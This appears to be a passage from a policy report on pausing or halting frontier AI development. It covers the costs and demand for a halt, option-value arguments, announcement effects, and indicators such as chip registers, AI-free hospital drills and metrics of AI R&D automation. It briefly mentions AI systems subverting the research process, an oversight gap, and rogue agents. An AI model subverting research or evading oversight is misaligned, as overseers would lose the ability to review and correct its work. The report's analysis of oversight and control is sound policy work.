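Demand and cost are separate in the model, but the same event can increase both. When a company replaces workers with AI, the workers get angry, and the company and its AI supplier have more to lose from a halt. If a wave of layoffs tripled demand and raised the weighted cost by half, the ratio of cost to demand would fall from 4 to 2 and a halt would become more likely. If the layoffs tripled demand but raised the cost fivefold, a halt would become less likely. Timing also matters, because the company saves money at once but the workers may have to wait two years for an election. If the government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, some of those people will have a reason to want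 the profits to continue.

A severe incident can raise the cost of stopping as well as the demand for it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). If attackers have powerful AI, defenders may need better AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. In the model, an incident that multiplies demand by five creates no opportunity to stop if it also makes continued development a quarter more valuable, because the weighted cost then rises from 4 to 5.

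Pachocki does not think this argument justifies racing. Sloan (2026) quotes him in *Pacing consensus* as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. A government could also try to separate the two effects by letting companies build defensive tools from existing models during a halt. That would satisfy officials only if they believed that nobody else was training a model that was better at attacks.

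A halt would often protect different people from those who bear its losses. Investors and employees of AI companies would lose much of the money, while the danger extends to people in other countries who cannot vote in American elections. Suppose a halt would cost shareholders $2tn and spare everybody else $3tn of expected harm. If politicians weigh the shareholders' losses twice as heavily, the halt won't happen, even though it would do more good than harm. Sudden panic could instead produce a halt that costs more than the harm it prevents.

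Age and health also divide people over a halt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that advanced AI might cure diseases and greatly extend life, so an old or sick person could lose a lot by waiting for it to become safer, while a young, healthy person could wait without losing as much. He doubts that concern for relatives changes the balance much, because grandparents and grandchildren care about each other.

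### What an early pause does to a later one

Katja Grace expects a first pause to build machinery, set a precedent and convince people that stopping is possible. The machinery is the most certain of these to be useful, but governments can build most of it without pausing, by registering chips, training inspectors and negotiating the text of a treaty. Only a real pause would show which arrangements failed under pressure.

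Whether a precedent helps depends on what people think of the first attempt. In the discussion of Grace's post, the reader who raised the Covid restrictions said that a measure is easier to repeat if people agree, at the time and afterwards, that it was effective and fair. Another reader pointed out that lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a halt to AI research. This is a good reason to expect people to resent a halt less, provided that existing services stay open and the stock market doesn't fall far.

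Failed attempts to stop an activity have had different consequences. The United States has never tried national Prohibition again. But after the voluntary pause in nuclear testing collapsed in 1961, the nuclear powers agreed a treaty against atmospheric tests just two years later. Fallout was still reaching people's food, so there was still a reason to stop testing.

An early AI pause might not have such visible support. If nothing terrible happened, supporters and opponents would disagree about whether the pause had been necessary, and the public would have little way of telling who was right. Bostrom warns that a pause could backfire if people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. A pause that produced working inspections or better tests would at least have visible results.

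The fear of using up goodwill too soon also confuses public support with a lead over competitors. A company or country that pauses alone does use up its lead, which is finite. A reader of Grace's post commented that they knew of nobody who believed an international pause was possible but could last only a few months. Public support might grow if people liked the pause. In the model, a disappointing pause that permanently reduced demand by a fifth would delay the six-year meeting point by almost a year, while a useful one that reduced the weighted cost by a fifth would bring it forward by the same amount. Grace's argument is stronger for a joint pause with a clear purpose than for a single country stopping early to set an example.

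### Leicht's case against trying

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht argues that a campaign for a pause can do damage even if no pause follows. He wrote the essay in spring 2026, a week after Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill for a moratorium on data centres. The idea had support from the left and right ends of American politics, and Leicht expected moderates to distance themselves from it because condemning the pause would be an easy way for a senator to seem balanced. He reports that moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill within hours, using terms including "idiocy" and "China First".

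Radical campaigners sometimes help moderates by making them look reasonable. Leicht thinks this cannot work here, because no moderate group is offering a milder version of the same policy.

He is even more worried about partial success. The groups that oppose AI want different things, and those concerned about jobs or electricity are larger than those concerned about extinction. Politicians who needed a win before the next primaries would pass whatever the coalition could agree on and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries outside American control. *We're Not Ready*, an essay from 2023, raised a similar worry that a campaign for an immediate pause might produce one in only some countries.

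A reader of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to Leicht's essay, noted that the moratorium bill already bans exports of advanced American chips to countries without comparable protections. The ban is only partial evidence against Leicht's prediction that the coalition would neglect exports, because Congress could remove it before passing the bill. Leicht also considers export controls inadequate, since supply chains can move and other countries already own many chips. Texas has since paused data-centre permits without restricting training, which gives his argument some support.

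His prediction about moderates looks weaker. The moratorium bill stalled, but this evidently did not make the subject untouchable, since Amodei's proposed federal law now gives moderates a milder version of the policy to support. The break-in at Hugging Face probably did more than the bill to bring this about, however, and Congress has not yet voted down a pause.

Bostrom adds two other ways a failed campaign could do harm. If people warn of disaster and none occurs, fewer will believe them next time. AI companies might also unite against the campaign and sideline safety researchers. But he thinks a failed campaign could also increase funding for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to stopping. So far the companies have not united. They split in 2026, when Anthropic financed candidates who wanted stricter rules.

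### Announcing a pause in advance

A government that wanted to avoid pausing too early could set a date for a later pause, but companies might then work faster to beat the deadline. Economists have described a similar effect in climate policy, called the green paradox, in which oil owners who expect a future tax may pump more now.

AI companies would have a strong reason to hurry to release the best model before a pause began. In June, Willison (2026) quoted an argument that a developer recovers a significant fraction of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Suppose a new model normally earns an extra $1bn a month for six months. If it were the best model available when a two-year pause began, no competitor could overtake it until the pause ended, and it might earn $24bn instead of $6bn.

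The same announcement would discourage investments that take longer. A data centre that opened shortly before the pause would have little time to earn money from training, so lenders might refuse to finance it. Announcing a pause could therefore speed up training in the short run while slowing data centre construction.

Governments could reduce the rush to train models before a pause by limiting the size of training runs as soon as they announced it. They could also start the pause at a set level of capability instead of on a set date, so that it would begin sooner if companies hurried. Customers need long notice before a model is retired, as the programmers who had to replace retired models found, but developers need much less before they stop training. A pause on training alone could therefore begin soon after its announcement without causing customers much trouble.

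### The value of keeping a choice open

Delay can have value when one of the choices is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea for decisions about natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a country could clear for farming. The country knows roughly what the crops would be worth but not what the forest might contain. If it waits, it can still clear or keep the forest once it finds out, but it can't undo clearing the forest now.

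Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new kind of AI model that nobody could recall after its release. The model has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a safe model from 100 points to 90.

| Choice | If safe | If dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it now | 100 | −150 | 25 |
| Never allow it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
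| Wait, learn nothing, then allow it | 90 | −150 | 18 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 90 | 0 | 63 |

A government that could decide only once would allow the model, because allowing it is worth 25 points and blocking it is worth 0. Waiting to learn the truth before deciding is worth 63. The information would add 45 points if it came without delay, and the delay subtracts 7 on average, for a net gain of 38. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the argument for waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It requires a step that is hard to undo, uncertainty about the result, and a chance to learn more by waiting.

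Waiting can be worthwhile even if the government is not certain to discover the danger during the year. In this example, a one-in-six chance is just enough. If there were no chance, the government would only lose time by waiting.

How much researchers would learn during a pause is therefore crucial. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's original theory assumed information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. That may not be true of AI, because some facts about advanced systems may become available only when somebody builds them. Researchers could use an early pause to study existing models, but perhaps not to discover the behaviour of much stronger ones. This favours a late pause, just below the dangerous level.

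Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that whether safety research finishes in time depends heavily on how fast it progresses. In his scenario, researchers have 30 months to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. With all computing power devoted to safety, this takes 17.2 months at the assumed rate of progress. If research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months and miss the deadline. Gan writes that nobody has measured this productivity. He also finds reasons to pause late, because safety research may go better with stronger models, and reasons to pause early, because a late pause can't undo the risks already taken.

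### The same argument on the other side

People who oppose a halt can also argue from option value, because a halt may be hard to undo too. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where waiting can cause permanent warming and acting can waste money that nobody can recover. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that governments rarely repeal regulations, which gives them a reason to learn more before adopting new ones.

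A temporary pause could become permanent. One reader of Grace's post expects this because a regulator has every incentive to prevent accidents and none to let the technology proceed, which the reader thinks is what happened with nuclear power. In the example, waiting to learn the truth is the better choice unless the chance of a permanent ban exceeds about 60 per cent. That limit falls as the government becomes less likely to discover the danger during the pause, to 38 per cent if it has an even chance and to about 2 per cent if it has a one-in-six chance.

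The loss from delay might also be far larger than the ten points in the example. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because people die every day of conditions that superintelligence might cure. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and still finds that a pause of months or a few years often makes sense once superintelligence is nearly ready. In his models, longer delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety research advances at a moderate pace, fast enough to help but too slow to finish soon.

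Leicht makes a related argument that if a pause ruined AI's investors, development might resume later under worse conditions than today's. Several private companies now lead development, democracies control most of the supply chain, and progress needs large data centres that governments can find. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that this treats the conditions after a pause as a matter of chance, when a pause with inspections would change which conditions were likely. Continuing doesn't preserve the present conditions either, since cheaper training is already making large data centres less necessary.

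Pausing and continuing are both reversible only to a degree, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* emphasises, and a delayed decision can come too late. A company can restart training within days of a short pause, as OpenAI did, but after several years it might have lost its engineers and suppliers. Nobody can recall a model that strangers have already copied. On that comparison, a short pause is the easier mistake to correct, though the advantage shrinks as the pause gets longer.

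Preparing for a halt without starting one would keep open the choice of whether to halt, but chip owners would lose some privacy and governments would gain new powers that they could misuse.

Ord prefers a moratorium on frontier AI development to a pause because a moratorium continues until society decides to lift it, whereas development resumes automatically after a pause. A moratorium lowers the risk of restarting before anyone has solved the problem but raises the risk of never restarting. Under the Senate's current rules, 41 senators could block a bill to lift a moratorium or to extend a pause.

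## How to measure whether the chance to halt is shrinking

Nobody tracks the chance of a halt directly, but governments could track what would be lost by stopping, how many people want to stop, and whether an order to stop would work. Some of these data already exist, but someone would have to start collecting the rest.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator of dependence should track what people would lose if AI stopped, which surveys of AI use don't show.

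Indicators also need to be published on a schedule, because if nothing appears for six months, readers can't tell whether nothing changed or nobody checked. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described plans for regular public assessments of whether the AI industry as a whole was at risk of losing control of its systems. METR's *Featured Research* lists a Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026, published in May, but most of its other entries cover one company, model or incident.

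People with a stake in the result should not control the measurement. Nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which their models would require caution, then moved them as competition grew, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Figures are harder to distort when two parties report them separately, as when a chipmaker declares a sale and the buyer declares the purchase.

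### Ten indicators

Italics mark sources that don't yet exist in a usable form.

| Group | Indicator | Source | How often | A halt is getting harder if | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Share of AI investment funded by debt | Company accounts | Quarterly | It rises | Leases and separate companies hide borrowing |
| Cost | Time needed to replace a model in critical services | *Survey by regulators* | Yearly | It lengthens | Operators may guess |
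| Cost | Share of critical operators with a tested fallback | *Regulators' records* | Yearly | It falls | Tests may be too easy |
| Cost | Length of military AI contracts | Procurement records | Continuous | It lengthens | Some contracts are secret |
| Demand | Support for a specific halt | *Repeated poll* | Twice a year | It falls | Answers cost people nothing |
| Demand | AI's rank among voters' priorities | Gallup; exit polls | Monthly; at elections | It falls | Worry about AI may appear under "jobs" |
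| Demand | Laws passed to restrict development | Legislative records | Continuous | Fewer pass, or others override them | Weak and strong laws count equally |
| Capacity | Legal power to order a halt | *Review by lawyers* | Yearly | Courts or legislators narrow it | Uncertain until somebody uses it |
| Capacity | Share of advanced chips whose location is known | *Chip register* | Quarterly | It falls | Misses smuggled chips |
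| Capacity | Readiness of methods to verify a pause | *Tests against skilled attackers* | Yearly | Progress stalls | Governments may keep results secret |

The time an agency takes to replace an AI model is a better measure of its dependence than the length of its contract, because American agencies can usually cancel a contract early. The Pentagon, which awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200m each according to IMD (2026), a Swiss business school, took seven months to replace Claude.

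Polls would be more useful if they described a particular halt and what people might lose. A pollster could ask everyone in a sample whether they support a two-year stop to training, but first warn half of them that share prices might fall by a fifth as a result. If support rose over a year from 55 to 65 per cent without the warning but stayed at 40 per cent with it, people would have become more worried about AI, but the expected loss would also be putting more of them off. A single question would not show both changes.

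Counting laws passed, rather than bills introduced, avoids giving credit for gestures. The bill for a national moratorium on data centres, for example, would not count. Whoever does the counting still has to read the laws, because one that makes companies publish safety plans does much less to make a halt possible than one that lets an official stop a training run.

The share of chips at known locations can rise even as the number unaccounted for grows. Suppose the world has 20 million advanced chips and governments can locate 95 per cent of them, leaving one million unaccounted for. If the total grows to 60 million and the share rises to 97 per cent, 1.8 million are unaccounted for. The register should therefore report both the share located and the number unaccounted for. Barnett suggests building tamper-resistant location tracking into new chips, so that a chip works only while it reports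 its location. He also warns that states might stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

A government could measure whether verification is ready by hiring experts to disguise a training run as ordinary customer service and seeing how often inspectors caught it. Barnett says verification methods must get beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. If experts in 2028 still think reliable remote monitoring is two to five years away, as Scher and colleagues did in 2025, the work will have stalled.

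### Who could order a halt

Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI on demand. The legal part is the easiest to check because laws are public.

No federal law in the United States expressly lets an official stop a training run. A president could try to use laws written for other purposes. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government make companies produce what the armed forces need. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions with a foreign connection, and export controls limit who may receive a technology. Companies would probably challenge any attempt to halt domestic training under these laws. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not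 given him that power.

Other industries have clearer rules. In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used its existing legal authority to order five reactors to shut down within 48 hours, because engineers had miscalculated how well the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require developers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the EU's AI Act, and to fine them if they refuse. But this power concerns what companies offer in Europe, so it would not stop a training run in Texas. Chinese regulators can order companies to suspend AI services, and Chinese courts are unlikely to obstruct a government that wanted to go further, but it is harder to judge whether officials would want to.

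A yearly review could ask lawyers in each major country who may order a halt, whether the order would cover training as well as sales, and how long it could last. Officials could also rehearse an order and measure how long it takes to reach every large data centre. A country that had the legal power to order a halt but took three months to use it would have missed most of the openings in the model of incidents and public demand.

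### A day without AI

A hospital, bank or public agency could measure its dependence by working without AI for one day a year. American hospitals in the Medicare programme must already hold two emergency exercises a year, and financial firms in the EU must test their plans for technology failures at least once a year. Neither rule singles out AI, but regulators could add the loss of AI to these exercises.

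Suppose a hospital uses AI to write up consultations, schedule patients and help read scans. A regulator picks an ordinary weekday and gives the hospital a few days' notice. On that day, staff do these jobs by hand. The AI that reads scans keeps running in the background, but only a safety officer can see its warnings and step in if a doctor misses something urgent. The hospital counts how many patients it sees that day and how many working days it then needs to clear the backlog, when it could see, say, 5 per cent more patients than usual each day.

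| Year | Patients on a normal day | Patients without AI | Lost output | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,000 | 900 | 10% | 2 days |
| 2028 | 1,100 | 880 | 20% | 4 days |
| 2029 | 1,200 | 780 | 35% | 7 days |

The hospital loses more in each successive exercise. By 2029 it sees fewer patients without AI than it did in 2027, which suggests it has lost staff or skills. In the earlier years, the loss grows partly because AI has made normal days more productive.

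As a rough estimate, if the 2029 loss continued for 20 working days, 8,400 patients would be waiting, and clearing the backlog at 60 a day would take 28 weeks. The true figure could be lower, because staff would get faster with practice, or higher, because they could not keep up a one-day pace for a month. Switching off working software for a day also cannot measure how long damaged systems would take to restore. After a cyberattack in May 2021 sent Irish hospitals back to paper, the health service took about four months to restore nearly all its systems.

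Hospitals would want to look resilient, so the regulator should choose the test date and check the records. A hospital might cope by sending patients to another that still had AI, so the regulator could occasionally test every hospital in a city at the same time to find out whether the whole system had spare capacity.

A complete shutdown would exaggerate the effects of a training-only pause, because the hospital would keep its existing models under such a pause. The hospital could spend a second day using a two-year-old model to see what it would lose if governments permitted only older ones. The exercises would also give staff some practice at working without AI, which might slow the loss of skills that the exercises were meant to measure.

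### How much AI research AI does

A halt would be less likely to hold if AI research were automated. Barnett notes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and development. Some measure how far automation has gone, for example by the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of staff. Others concern human oversight, including how often reviewers miss errors in AI's work and how often AI systems subvert the research process. Chan and colleagues are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the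 gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by giving reviewers better tools.

Chan and colleagues think no single metric is enough. A company might cut its research staff from 1,000 to 800 because AI had replaced some of them or because the company was short of money. If it also spent more on computing and its remaining researchers wrote less code themselves, automation would be the more likely explanation. Companies hold most of the data, and some of it is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments collect it in confidence, perhaps as totals for the industry.

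METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close to an outside audit of this kind. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though the 95 per cent confidence interval on its own benchmark index ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

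Staff reported far larger gains. Those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had answered informal polls with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The benchmark index is flawed too, since it covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

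Outsiders can't check much of METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but secrecy also suits Anthropic commercially. A government inspector with a legal right to the data could check it without publishing it. For now, outside evaluators depend on company policy for access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

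Even with accurate figures, someone must still decide when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both report measures of research automation, but neither has proposed a value that would trigger limits. Anthropic's safety policy does have a threshold called "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. When a threshold is written in words, people can dispute whether it has been crossed just when a quick decision matters most.

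### Why a single index misleads

A single number combining all these indicators would be convenient. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* does something similar for the danger from uncontrolled AI, with midnight as the point at which such AI could do serious harm. IMD set the clock at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024, then moved it to 26 that December (IMD, 2024), 20 in September 2025 (IMD, 2025), and 18 in March 2026. It was still at 18 on 5 September, several weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face.

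IMD follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and combines the results with expert judgement. It considers how sophisticated AI is, how independently it works, what it can do in the physical world, and how well governments regulate it. The tracking system is proprietary, so outsiders can't work out why one set of events moved the clock by two minutes and another by four. In explaining the March change, IMD discussed new models, humanoid robots, the Pentagon's AI strategy and the enforcement of Europe's AI law. Enforcement should move the clock away from midnight, but readers see only the combined effect of all these developments.

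The clock was not meant to measure the chance of a halt, and IMD does not claim to predict anything. The clock could also move towards midnight while a halt became more likely, because news of greater danger can increase support for stopping.

An index designed for halting could also mislead if it averaged its components. If the chance of a decision to halt is 90 per cent and the chance that the halt would hold is 10 per cent, the chance of success is 9 per cent. If both are 50 per cent, the chance of success is 25 per cent. The average is 50 per cent in both cases, so the index would not show this difference, or that enforcement is what needs fixing in the first case.

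The Doomsday Clock, an older index run by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has attracted similar criticism. *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, from the newsletter fasterplease, criticizes it for combining nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and other threats, and for moving away from midnight in the 1960s despite nuclear near misses. A single number attracts more attention than a table of ten, but a government needs the table to decide what to do.

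### Tracking without a warning line

Barnett believes there are no reliable indicators that a point of no return is approaching. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Nobody can yet measure whether an AI system could develop a catastrophically dangerous successor by itself. Governments might realize they had passed the point of no return only afterwards, so he recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clearer signal.

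Canada's cod fishery shows how a reassuring number can make a decline worse. In the 1980s trawlers off Newfoundland kept catching plenty of cod, partly because the remaining fish gathered in dense groups and crews had become better at finding them. Officials relied partly on those catches when they set quotas, and they set them too high. In 1992 the government had to close the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work. A measure of AI dependence could fail in the same way. For example, firms could keep passing tests of whether they can work without AI by relying on the same few experienced employees, then lose that ability when those employees retire.

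But the cod case is also a reason to keep measuring. Government research ships had been finding signs of fewer cod than the trawlers' catches suggested, and officials who trusted the ships more would have cut quotas sooner. Barnett himself wants governments to track AI capabilities through compulsory reporting, outside audits and perhaps inspectors stationed at AI companies.

Tracking is therefore useful but insufficient. It can show which way things are moving and whether a remedy is working, but not how much time a government has left. It helps most with problems that governments can still reverse. For example, if fewer hospitals pass their fallback tests, regulators can require more training and see whether the results improve the next year. Tracking helps less with irreversible events, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, because an indicator can only record them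 once it is too late.

The main danger is that officials will treat any reading short of disaster as a reason to wait. To guard against this, they could start the cheaper preparations now, such as registering chips and testing fallbacks, whatever the indicators show. For stronger measures, they could agree on trigger levels in advance, as in a conditional pause, and accept some false alarms. They could also treat a missing report as a bad result, so that a company couldn't avoid a trigger by withholding its data.
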